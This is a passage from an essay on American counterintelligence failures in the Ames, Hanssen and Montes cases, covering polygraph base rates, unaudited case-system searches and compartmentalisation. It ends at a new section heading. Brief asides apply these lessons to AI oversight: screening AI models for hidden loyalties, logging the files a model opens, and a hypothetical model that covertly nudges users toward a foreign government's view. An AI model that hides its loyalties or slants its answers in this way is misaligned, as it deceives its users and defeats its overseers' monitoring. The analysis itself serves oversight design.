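In November 1989 one of Ames's colleagues reported suspicions about him. The colleague knew that Ames had been short of money before his posting to Rome, that he had had access to the lost cases, and that Rosario's family wasn't rich. A single CIA investigator followed up the tip. He found no mortgage on the $540,000 house and three cash transactions since 1985 totaling about $50,000.

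In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. He also had reason to be cautious, because he had just spent a year investigating another employee in the Soviet division who lived far beyond a CIA salary, and that employee had shown that the money was a spouse's inheritance. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, working from very limited information, reported that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. That report and Ames's latest polygraph result led investigators to put the inquiry on hold. The CIA Inspector General thought that the failure to pursue Ames's finances properly had delayed his identification by at least two years.

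A new team of two CIA and two FBI members had begun work that summer. It listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the compromised cases and picked 29 for closer attention. The CIA members relied partly on personal impressions, which one called "vibes". The FBI members, who mostly didn't know the employees, looked at access. Ames was on everyone's list, though some investigators suspected others more.

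In the spring of 1992 the investigator finally received orders to complete his work on Ames's finances. Credit card companies reported that the couple were charging up to $30,000 a month. Another team member had been building a chronology of Ames's activities, including his lunches with Chuvakhin, and in August 1992 compared the lunches with the bank records. Ames had usually made large cash deposits on the business day after a lunch.

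The timing of the payments was much stronger evidence than the wealth alone. A rich family in Colombia or emerald smuggling could explain the money, but not why cash arrived each time Ames had lunch with a Soviet diplomat.

Investigators could have discovered the match years earlier. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the records of the meetings and the deposits were available in 1987 and 1988, and that only about forty CIA employees had had access to nearly all the lost cases. Checking forty people's finances and contacts would have been manageable. But the CIA and the FBI held different parts of the evidence and had no joint team to request it.

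Even after the match, managers at both agencies waited for the team's final report, which came out in March 1993. The FBI investigated Ames in earnest only after that. In September its agents found a torn note in his rubbish about a planned meeting in Bogotá, which convinced them of his guilt.

### The two polygraph tests

The CIA gave Ames a polygraph test on 2 May 1986, about a year after he began spying. When the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him, his responses consistently indicated deception. Ames said that his work involved recruitment attempts, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he worried about being approached in Rome. The examiner went through the questions again, decided that he was truthful, and described him as "bright [and] direct".

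FBI specialists who studied the charts in June 1993 thought the examiner had never resolved this response. They also saw signs of deception when Ames answered questions about disclosing secrets. But by then the FBI was investigating him as the probable mole, and deception is easier to see in a chart when you already suspect the person.

By the autumn of 1990 investigators wanted to give Ames another polygraph test because of his unexplained money. They decided to wait for his next routine test, due in 1991, so that he wouldn't realize they suspected him. The Office of Security also interviewed his colleagues. One said that his salary didn't explain his spending. Another said they didn't think Ames was a spy but wouldn't be surprised if he were, and then took the remark back. The office finished this investigation on 12 April 1991, the day of the test, and the examiner didn't have the results.

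The examiner therefore asked only the standard financial question, whether Ames was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames said no and showed no sign of deception. In a sense his answer was true, since he had plenty of money. He also didn't react when asked if he was working for a foreign intelligence service. But he did react when asked about concealed contacts with foreigners, and kept reacting for several hours. The examiner stopped the session and declared it incomplete. Four days later a different examiner repeated the questions, saw no reaction, and passed him. The first examiner noted that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

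Ames said that passing the 1986 polygraph test had given him confidence. The investigators felt that the 1991 test and background check had given him "a clean bill of health".

The CIA Inspector General blamed the way the CIA had used the polygraph rather than the technique itself. The 1986 examination was deficient, and in 1991 nobody gave the examiners the information that might have changed their questions. This criticism is fair in Ames's case, but a test for screening a whole workforce also has to work on employees no one has any information about.

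### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether polygraph tests can detect deception. Its committee based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, nearly all of them weaker than it would have liked. In the laboratory studies, the median accuracy index was 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one liar and one truthful person, a test with that index would rate the liar as more deceptive about 86 times in 100.

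All these studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask precise questions, such as whether someone took a particular file yesterday. Screening requires vague questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to someone unauthorized, and honest people may be unsure of the answer. The committee concluded that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

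It then worked through an example with a generous index of 0.90, in which 10,000 employees take the test and 10 of them are spies. The examiners must choose a threshold for how strong a reaction counts as failure. A strict threshold fails people for fairly weak reactions and so catches most spies, while a lenient one fails people only for strong reactions and so spares most loyal employees.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
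|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

With the strict threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. The lenient threshold reduces that to 41 people, but eight spies pass and keep their access. The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

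The problem is the base rate. Under the strict threshold, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees fail, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. Before the test, the odds for any employee are 1 to 999. After a failed test, they are 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

Now suppose that the same examiners test 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 1 and a failed test raises them to 5 to 1, so 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. The test is as accurate as before, but these people were much more likely to be guilty to begin with. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms for each spy caught far more than accuracy or the threshold does. The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect screen for something rare, including questions that auditors ask AI models about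 whom they serve.

This suggests that in a case like Ames's, the polygraph is better used on a short list of suspects. If one mole was among the 198 people on the joint team's list, about 32 innocent people would have failed a strict test with the same accuracy. Among the forty with the broadest access, about six would have. The team planned to test everyone on its list who hadn't taken a polygraph since 1985, but Ames was exempt because he had passed two since then.

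The National Research Council acknowledged that screening might still deter some people from spying and prompt others to confess. Howard did make damaging admissions during a polygraph test, and the CIA dismissed him, but the dismissal also gave him the grievance that led him to the KGB. As for deterrence, Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known that he faced a test the following year. But he may have said this to excuse himself, and the test didn't stop him once he had started.

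The committee weighed these benefits against the danger that officials who trust the polygraph too much will relax other precautions. The investigators did something like this in 1991, when they let a passed test weigh against the evidence of unexplained cash deposits. The committee recommended that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), which announced the findings, advised the government not to rely on polygraph screening to identify spies.

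The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had asked for many of its staff to take polygraph tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, it later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. This should reduce the number of false alarms roughly tenfold. But someone who fails is more likely than before to be a spy only if spies are more common in the jobs the department still screens.

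## Robert Hanssen: an FBI spy with unaudited access to the files

Robert Hanssen was a mole in the FBI, the agency that leads the hunt for spies inside the United States. He joined in 1976, worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence, and sold secrets to Moscow on and off from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. The CIA had at least tested Ames, but the FBI hardly checked Hanssen and did little to confine him to the files his work required.

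Two official inquiries examined the case. A commission chaired by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* in 2002. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Performance*, the public summary of a 674-page classified report, in 2003.

### Three periods of spying

Hanssen began spying in New York, eight months after joining a counterintelligence squad there. While on duty, he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at a Soviet trade organisation. Over the next year and a half the GRU paid him at least $21,000. His worst disclosure was the identity of "Top Hat", the highest-ranking military intelligence officer ever to spy for the West. According to the Webster Commission, Hanssen named him because he feared the man might be a threat. In the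 spring of 1981 Hanssen's wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement. He says he confessed to a priest, who told him he needn't turn himself in but suggested giving the money to charity, and that he then broke off contact with the GRU.

In October 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB, which he thought was more professional than the GRU and paid better. He used the name Ramon Garcia and never told his handlers who he was. He asked for $100,000 and received $50,000. To protect himself, he named three Soviet officers working for the Americans: Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had given the KGB the same information at about the same time, so the KGB had two sources that confirmed each other. The Soviets executed two of the men and sentenced the third to 15 years' hard labour.

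Over the next six years Hanssen gave the KGB thousands of pages on subjects including American nuclear war strategy and the whereabouts of KGB defectors. He handed over what he called a complete compendium of double-agent operations. He also revealed that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department diplomat, and Bloch's Soviet handlers warned him in time for him to avoid prosecution. The KGB paid Hanssen three diamonds and at least $500,000 in cash.

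Hanssen stopped spying in December 1991, out of guilt, he said. The Inspector General doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new mole hunt. In July 1993 he tried to resume, approaching a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building and introducing himself as an FBI agent. The officer refused his package. The Russians thought the approach was an official provocation and protested to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation, and Hanssen followed its progress on the FBI's computers.

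By 1999 Hanssen had heavy debts and wanted $100,000 from the Russians to clear them. The Inspector General dates his return to spying to July of that year, while the Webster Commission dates it to October. In November 2000 he left the Russians between 500 and 1,000 sheets, the largest package he ever produced. The commission estimated that he passed 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks in all. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and at least three of them were executed.

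### Files he had no need to see

Before he had any counterintelligence job, Hanssen worked on a criminal squad in New York, where he discovered that anyone could enter the room where the office kept its closed files. Nobody monitored who went in. He spent hours there reading Soviet espionage cases and worked out the identities of some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources.

His later jobs gave him legitimate access to much of the same material, so the need-to-know rule did little to restrict him. In the early 1980s he helped prepare the FBI's budget requests to Congress, which required collecting sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. He then moved to the Soviet Analytical Unit, which dealt with the FBI's most sensitive sources. He returned there as a supervisor in 1987 and later told the Inspector General that he had found the post "overwhelmingly attractive"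 because of the access it gave him.

But he also went well beyond what these jobs required. He walked into meetings uninvited and visited old colleagues to talk about their cases. In 1993, when his work concerned economic espionage and nuclear proliferation, he went to his old section and printed summaries of current double-agent cases from a system he had set up. He tried to give those summaries to the GRU officer in the garage. He copied documents on FBI photocopiers and carried them out of the building. He once took a highly classified volume about the response to a nuclear attack, photographed it on the back seat of his car, and returned it.

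The Webster Commission blamed the FBI's habits as a police force. Criminal investigators succeed by sharing what they know, and a leak usually endangers one prosecution. FBI agents who had built their careers on such cases saw rules about access as an obstacle. The commission thought this culture was wholly at odds with intelligence work, where a leak can lead to many deaths.

This openness also kept the FBI from using compartments to list suspects after a leak. The team that the FBI set up after losing Motorin and Martynov couldn't establish exactly who in the bureau had access to the two cases. Hanssen knew that the FBI was unlikely to trace a lost case back to him.

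### The computerised case system

In 1995 the FBI introduced the Automated Case Support system, a database meant to hold the records of all its criminal and intelligence investigations. Almost every FBI employee could use it. An agent could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the office that had opened it. If someone without permission tried to open certain kinds of restricted case, the system quietly alerted the agent in charge.

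These controls seem to have worked when people used them properly, but many employees didn't know how. One specialist estimated that half the agents she supported didn't know they could restrict a file until she told them, after which they restricted about half their cases. Agents sometimes attached a document to both a restricted case and an unrestricted administrative file, where anyone could read it. They also often entered restricted documents with a short description that everybody could still see. Hanssen found these descriptions "very revealing".

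Hanssen was by then the FBI's liaison officer at the State Department, a job that took a few hours a day. The FBI gave him a computer there that was connected to the case system. The bureau's head of security explained in *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* that Hanssen's legitimate permissions gave him all the access he needed. His rank also gave him access to cases normally limited to the field offices that ran them. The FBI later determined that about 500 of the documents he had opened should have had tighter restrictions, though much of what he found was generally available. The quiet alert did not help because it worked only if someone had restricted the file and the system refused him access.

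The FBI's New York office shows how stricter compartments might have protected sources. Before the system launched, the office's intelligence agents tested it and asked an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to look for weaknesses. With an ordinary user's access, the intern opened several restricted files in one afternoon. After that, the office generally refused to enter certain national-security information into the system, against FBI policy. After Hanssen's arrest, the bureau found that he had endangered only two of New York's human sources, both through paper documents that other offices had received and entered. The Washington office had been more willing to use the system, and he compromised many of its sources.

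The comparison is rough, because the two offices had different sources and Hanssen may have had other reasons to look at Washington's. New York's secrecy also kept agents elsewhere from finding information that might have solved a case. Some counterespionage units built private databases, which the FBI's security staff did not supervise.

### Searches that nobody reviewed

Hanssen also used the case system to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the names of agents who hunted spies, and the phrase "dead drops", the hiding places where a spy and a handler leave things for each other. He looked up the places he used and checked whether the FBI had budgeted money to watch them.

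An employee might look himself up once out of curiosity, but repeated searches for a hiding place that only a spy and his handlers should know about are much harder to explain innocently. The Inspector General concluded that an audit of these searches would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating.

The system had recorded Hanssen's searches, and Justice Department regulations required the FBI to audit its use. But the FBI reviewed an employee's record only after an allegation of wrongdoing. No one had accused Hanssen, so the FBI didn't review the searches that might have raised suspicion. The Webster Commission also found that some FBI systems had too few staff to carry out the required audits.

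Regular audits would probably have deterred Hanssen as well as informed the FBI. He told the commission that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, he probably wouldn't have made those queries. The audits might not have caught him, but he would have lost his best means of watching the mole hunt and much of the material he sold. A company that gives an AI model access to its files can likewise log every file the model opens, but the log won't expose anything unless someone examines it.

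### The checks he never faced

In 25 years the FBI never asked Hanssen to take a polygraph test or fill in a detailed financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, 20 years after he joined.

That investigation was superficial, as such investigations usually were at the FBI. The main investigators couldn't see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mostly interviewed people Hanssen had suggested, and they didn't interview him. Nobody resolved the questions that came up about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector. The FBI's investigators had a checklist from the days of J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972. The checklist's acronym was CARLABFAD, for character, associates, responsibility, loyalty and five other qualities. The Webster Commission found that some investigators simply asked a colleague whether the person was CARLABFAD.

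After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the National Security Division proposed random polygraph tests. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. This was a reasonable concern, and since Ames had passed two polygraphs, there is little reason to be confident that one would have caught Hanssen. But the leaders introduced almost no other safeguards instead.

Hanssen said that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. He kept KGB cash in a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and explained his spending with stories about family wealth and good investments. Analysis of that account would have shown large deposits he couldn't explain. However, the Inspector General found that he also hid cash, sometimes $100,000, in a gym bag at home. If he had expected someone to check the account, he could have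 kept more of the money at home.

He also told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy has reason to blame his employer's security, but a letter he wrote to the Russians in November 2000 supports the claim. In it he noted that he could now face the death penalty for helping them, then told them that they overestimated the FBI's ability to stop him. The harsher penalty evidently mattered less to him than the low chance of getting caught.

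### A respectable life and careless handling of secrets

Hanssen's colleagues saw a married man with six children who went to mass every day and belonged to Opus Dei, a conservative Catholic organisation. He openly disliked communism. He had no drinking or gambling problem and did not spend conspicuously at work, so he showed almost none of the signs that should have made people suspicious of Ames.

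There were some signs at home. Hanssen spent KGB money on cars, school fees and a stripper, for whom he bought a Mercedes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*, he gave inconsistent explanations of how he paid for an addition to his house. In 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in cash in a drawer, and reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report. No rule required him to pass it on, and the FBI had no office that collected such reports.

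The way Hanssen handled secrets at work was a warning sign. In the early 1980s he told people in other divisions and agencies about Soviet sources. After 1987 he gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning. Colleagues decided he couldn't be trusted and tried informally to limit what he saw. Someone reported the defector incident to a supervisor, who wrote nothing down, and Hanssen kept his access.

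In 1992 Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers and read highly sensitive Soviet counterintelligence documents. He grew nervous and reported the break-in to his managers as a demonstration of the FBI's poor computer security, and nobody questioned him. While he was at the State Department, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on his machine. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. The technicians documented the incident and referred it to the official in charge of security, but it never reached his personnel or security file.

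One of these incidents came up again in 1997, when FBI investigators asked Earl Pitts, a former agent who had pleaded guilty to spying, whether he knew of anyone else working for the Russians. Pitts said he didn't know for certain, but had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the hacking.

Hanssen's security breaches showed that he was unfit to handle secrets, and the FBI could have removed his access for that reason without deciding whether he was loyal. Breaches usually result from carelessness, and the Inspector General accepted that Hanssen's did not necessarily point to espionage. Someone had to see all the incidents together to notice the pattern, but supervisors were reluctant to report breaches and no unit at headquarters had the job of collecting them. The FBI's practice was also to report an incident only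 if it had caused actual damage, which is usually impossible to know when the person responsible is secretly a spy.

### The wrong suspect at the CIA

Ames's spying did not account for all the losses, so after his arrest in 1994 the FBI kept looking for another mole, reportedly one who had done even more harm. It decided early that this person worked for the CIA. The Inspector General thought it understandable that the FBI made a particular CIA officer its main suspect, given what it knew at the time. But the investigators became more convinced of his guilt even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence against him.

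Some of his behaviour was ambiguous or suspicious. The investigators also believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to him, so they were less willing to question the result. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a significant KGB mole and asked whether the department could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers doubted he was the right man and expected the department to decline, but there was no doubt in the report. The FBI also left out weaknesses in its evidence, so the department's lawyers couldn't judge the case properly. CIA officers might have objected, but they were junior partners in the investigation.

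The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might work there and believed that he had betrayed FBI operations. The Inspector General found that the bureau was reluctant to consider itself the source of a leak without a lead to a specific employee. It had started investigating the CIA without such a lead. Angleton had made the opposite mistake, seeing moles throughout his own service.

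In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across this investigation while searching the case system. The FBI had meant to keep its documents out of the system, but staff had entered many of them by mistake. Within a day he worked out the CIA officer's name. He decided to warn the KGB, and later said he wanted to "save" the man. He also noticed when the FBI removed its surveillance devices from the suspect's home and when new documents stopped appearing, and concluded that the investigation was over and that the FBI might investigate him next.

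In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. The Inspector General's public summary does not name the source, but journalists later reported that a former KGB officer had sold the FBI material from the KGB's file on its anonymous agent. The material included a recorded telephone call in which FBI staff recognised Hanssen's voice. He had hidden his name from the KGB so that no one there could betray it, but he couldn't control what the KGB kept in its file.

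The FBI offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him, and he started there on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 the Russians had left for him at a hiding place. They arrested him six days later, just after he left a package at another hiding place. The FBI cleared the CIA officer, and in May 2002 a court sentenced Hanssen to life imprisonment.

In 2007 the Inspector General called recruiting people inside hostile intelligence services the most valuable tool for identifying moles. Hanssen's case supports this, since years of analysis had pointed to the wrong agency. But the method works least well against moles in counterintelligence, who are the most important to catch. Philby, Ames and Hanssen all worked there, and each betrayed people on the Soviet side who might have exposed him. The person who exposed Hanssen succeeded partly because Hanssen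 did not find out in time.

### What the FBI changed

The FBI created a Security Division, a system for recording security breaches, and a unit to look for moles in its own ranks. It required more employees to take polygraph tests and introduced financial disclosure forms in 2003. By 2006 about 10,000 employees were filing the forms, and the FBI hoped to reach all 19,000 with access to the most sensitive intelligence by 2008.

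In October 2001 the FBI's leaders removed access restrictions from many kinds of case, after agents investigating the 11 September attacks complained that the restrictions kept them from relevant files. Users had less than a day to ask for exceptions. The Webster Commission accepted that the change might be defensible, but criticised the leaders for making it essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff. Restoring the restrictions later could not undo the exposure, because the files had already been open to employees across the FBI.

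The Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found considerable improvement in computer security, though the details of the new monitoring are classified. But the FBI still had no fully working central collection of adverse information about its employees, and sharing that information depended too much on managers knowing one another. The mole-hunting unit had spent years with other duties, and the FBI had only just agreed to let it concentrate on moles. The old case system was still in use because its planned replacement had failed, at a cost that GCN, a trade publication, put at $100 million. The one instructor responsible for training new agents and analysts to use the old system had not visited a field office in two years.

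The review also described a case that began after these reforms. Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had worked in the Vice President's office, became an FBI analyst in July 2004. He had already been passing classified documents to Philippine politicians and officials. In his FBI polygraph test, he denied ever disclosing secrets, and the examiner found no sign of deception. From September he searched the case system for material on the Philippines, which had nothing to do with his job.

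In November a colleague saw the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" on Aragoncillo's screen and reported it the same day, mentioning that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The security officer reasoned that a spy was unlikely to do this on a screen that faced the room. He walked past Aragoncillo's desk a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and did not check the computer log.

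In March 2005 immigration officials contacted the FBI because Aragoncillo had intervened on behalf of a former Philippine police official they had arrested. The FBI treated this as possible misconduct unrelated to security. It did not audit his searches until the summer, when the head of the office learned of the colleague's report. The audits showed that he had regularly searched for his own name, and had printed or downloaded more than 100 documents he did not need for his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within days and arrested him in September.

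## Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha: Cuban agents in the US government

Ames and Hanssen both spied for money, and an early look at either man's bank account would have turned up cash he couldn't explain. Cuban intelligence instead usually recruits people who share its politics. Two of its agents, Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha, each worked in the US government for more than 20 years. Montes became the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American military with intelligence, and spied from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Rocha became an ambassador, and the Justice Department didn't charge him until December 2023, long after he had left the diplomatic service.

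The main public source on Montes is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Its inspectors reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed Montes and dozens of officials.

### Recruited before she joined

In 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department, where she helped decide which government records the public could see, and was finishing coursework for a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. She was angry about American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and most of her fellow students and professors agreed with her. That summer a fellow student who was working for Cuban intelligence asked if she would like to meet friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated. In December, over dinner in New York, Montes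 agreed without hesitation to work with a Cuban intelligence officer to help Nicaragua. Three months later she travelled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague.

The FBI did a background check on Montes in 1980 for her Justice Department job, and the people it interviewed said she was loyal and had a flawless reputation. They may well have been right, since nobody had recruited her yet.

At the Justice Department, Montes could see only the papers her work required, and most of them were old. She applied to the DIA in June 1985 and started there that September. It is unclear who chose the agency. Montes always insisted the choice was her own, but during her plea negotiations her lawyer said the Cubans had picked the DIA and helped her with the application.

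The DIA needed analysts for the war in El Salvador, so it gave Montes access to highly classified material before it had finished checking her background. The check ended in June 1986 and raised several concerns, including that she had claimed a master's degree that the university didn't formally award until 1988. Because she was still on probation, the personnel office was supposed to consider dismissing her. Officials couldn't agree whether security or personnel should handle the problem, and she kept her job and her access. The DIA could have acted on her dishonesty without deciding whether she was loyal, just as the FBI could have acted on Hanssen's security breaches.

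A Justice Department official had also suggested that Montes was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. When an investigator raised this in 1986, she replied that a citizen had the right to disagree with her government. She was correct, and a loyal employee would have said the same, so her answer gave the investigator no evidence about her loyalty. She later admitted that the interview had made her realise she had to be much more careful about voicing her opinions.

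### Why the usual signs were missing

Montes lived alone in a modest flat, and the inspectors found no credible evidence that Cuba had paid her anything close to what Ames and Hanssen received. She said she would have refused payment. She thought she had a "moral right" to help Cuba against a country that was trying to destroy its government, and she described herself as working "with" the Cubans rather than for them. They treated her as a partner, letting her decide which subjects to report on and meeting her near Washington because she was nervous about taking the train to New York. When she fell out with the friend who had been spying alongside her, they took special care to assure her that they trusted her.

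She also carried no classified documents out of the building, because guards at the DIA searched bags at random. She memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards or told her handlers in person. From 1986 to 1998 she met them every two or three weeks, usually for lunch at a restaurant near a Metro station, which would have looked ordinary to an observer.

Hanssen searched the FBI's files freely because nobody reviewed the logs. Montes believed the DIA could trace what its employees did on their computers, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General thought the agency's warnings about monitoring might have deterred her from downloading secrets. This supports Hanssen's claim that audits would have changed his behaviour. But deterrence achieves little against someone whose job already provides the secrets,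 and once Montes was responsible for Cuba, her ordinary work gave her much of what Cuban intelligence wanted.

During a periodic check in 1991, Montes admitted that she had given the DIA a false date for past drug use. A reviewer said she seemed inclined to "twist the truth" but thought the lie was too old to justify action, and the agency renewed her access. The next year she used the Privacy Act, which lets Americans see records the government holds on them, to request her own security file. The DIA gave it to her, and she photographed it for the Cubans.

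Montes also passed a polygraph test, which is unsurprising because polygraphs work poorly for screening. The inspectors still recommended testing every applicant for a DIA job with access to Top Secret material. They argued that this would deter spies from applying, and cited four who would have avoided any job that required a test. Deterrence is a better argument here than accuracy, because Montes was already a Cuban agent when she applied and knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA, didn't test applicants.

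An agent who acts from conviction has to hide her views, but she has no secret income to conceal or explain with an invented rich relative. Montes had expressed her views openly until 1986. Many of her colleagues still knew roughly what she thought about Nicaragua and Cuba, but none found it extreme enough to worry about. As with student communism in the 1930s, far too many loyal people held similar views for hers to be a useful indicator. A secretly loyal AI model would be even harder to catch through its finances or past statements, because nobody has to pay it and it has no student years in which it might have spoken carelessly.

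### Shaping what the government believed

Montes took over the DIA's work on Cuba in February 1993. Supervisors gave her the hardest problems, and some in the Defense Department called her "Ms. Cuba". The director of central intelligence, who oversaw all the American intelligence agencies, awarded her one of his highest honours. Analysts at other agencies thought less of her and found her rigid, but their complaints were about her manner and judgement.

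Her position let her do harm both by telling Cuba what the United States knew and by influencing what the United States believed. She wrote assessments of Cuba's armed forces, briefed members of Congress, and helped draw up the national directives that set what American intelligence officers should find out about Cuba from human sources. If Cuban intelligence knew in advance what those officers were looking for, it could prepare false answers and arrange for them to hear those answers. The DIA complained that a draft of the inspectors' review had neglected Cuba's use of deception.

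It is hard to say how far Montes slanted her analysis. The published review doesn't identify any assessment that she falsified, and she said she tried hard never to write anything at work that the available intelligence couldn't support. But an analyst can mislead without writing anything false. She can give more space to reports that make Cuba look harmless, describe a doubtful source as slightly more doubtful than it is, or leave out a question. Honest analysts make such choices every day and often disagree about them. Checking her references would not have revealed this kind of slanting, because the references were real.

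This kind of harm is also difficult to repair. After Ames, the CIA could list the operations he had betrayed, but nobody can list the conclusions officials would have reached if someone else had written about Cuba for eight years. Banerjee's imagined model, which nudges users towards Pyongyang's view in a small share of its conversations, would do similar damage.

### The colleague who reported her

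On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Florida that had dropped leaflets over Havana. Earlier that month the Center for Defense Information, a think tank in Washington, had taken several retired American admirals and generals to Cuba. Montes arranged for government officials to question members of the delegation the day before the attack. Around 25 February a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame.

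One of Montes's colleagues doubted that this was a coincidence and suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged the events, with her help, to influence American opinion. He knew that she opposed American policy on Cuba. He had heard that on the day after the attack, while working with a crisis team at the Pentagon, she took a phone call, became visibly agitated and left two hours early. Montes said she had been exhausted. In April he reported his concerns to the DIA.

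A DIA investigator interviewed her seven months later, in November. At first she thought the interview was part of the routine renewal of her clearance. When she realised it was about the aircraft, she relaxed and answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting on 23 February, and the investigator couldn't substantiate the allegation.

The colleague was right to suspect Montes, but it isn't clear that he was right about the aircraft. The investigator tested that specific theory, and when it failed, the DIA did not go on to ask whether she worked for Cuba at all. Philby's interrogators had similarly focused on how Maclean got his final warning. Montes's relief suggests that she had expected worse questions.

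The DIA's regular reinvestigation of Montes, under way at the same time, ended in March 1997 without noting any security concern. Over the next few years she gained access to several more secret programmes. When the DIA later commented on the draft review, it asked the inspectors to delete the word "loyalty", saying that its source in 1996 had questioned her personal views about Cuba, not her loyalty.

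### Matching the clues to a person

By 1998 American investigators knew that Cuba had an agent in the US government, but they didn't know who it was. When the FBI arrested Montes, its agents told her that information from a senior Cuban intelligence official had implicated her. This may have been true, or they may have said it to make her talk. The published version of the review leaves out most of the clues, but readers can piece together two.

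The first clue was that the agent had travelled to Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba. Investigators tried to find out who had flown there, but the air force routinely destroyed those passenger records after six months. The second was a vague reference to "safe". The DIA had a computer system for classified messages called SAFE (Support for the Analyst's File Environment), but the FBI had no particular reason to connect the two.

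Early on, investigators thought the unknown agent most likely worked for the CIA, the same assumption that misled the FBI in its search for Hanssen. An FBI supervisor said his agents were working methodically through the possibilities and hadn't yet reached the Defense Department.

In 2000 the DIA's counterintelligence agents learned the basic facts the FBI was working from. According to the DIA, they identified Montes and contacted the FBI on the same day. Her travel vouchers confirmed a trip that fitted the case. The FBI at first rejected her as a suspect and changed its mind only after several contentious meetings, the decisive one on 13 October 2000.

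The FBI had the clues for more than two years but couldn't interpret them. The DIA could have done so at once, but it hadn't seen them. Compartmentalization caused this problem, and rivalry made it worse. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General counted at least 11 cases in which indifferent managers had impeded information sharing. It also thought that a formal written referral from the DIA might have made the FBI act faster. The DIA replied that the FBI usually took eight or nine months to answer such referrals.

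Unlike behavioural indicators, clues like these describe one particular person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people used the message system. If one in 500 of them had been to Guantánamo in the right period, 20 people remain. Another independent fact that is true of one person in 20 would leave about one name. Searching the same 10,000 for heavy drinking or left-wing opinions would have left hundreds. The method requires a fragment of information from the other side, but it doesn't depend on the spy's motives or on how careful she is at work.

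The FBI then watched Montes for almost a year, hoping that she would lead it to other Cuban agents. At least 85 Defense Department employees knew about the investigation, but she later said that nobody at the DIA had given it away. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA was about to assign her work on the war in Afghanistan, and its director wanted the matter settled before the bombing began. The FBI arrested her on 21 September. She had noticed a week earlier that she was being followed, but did not flee because she felt she couldn't abandon the people she was helping. She pleaded guilty and received 25 years in prison. One counterintelligence official told the inspectors that they caught her only because they "got lucky".

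### An ambassador and a false handler

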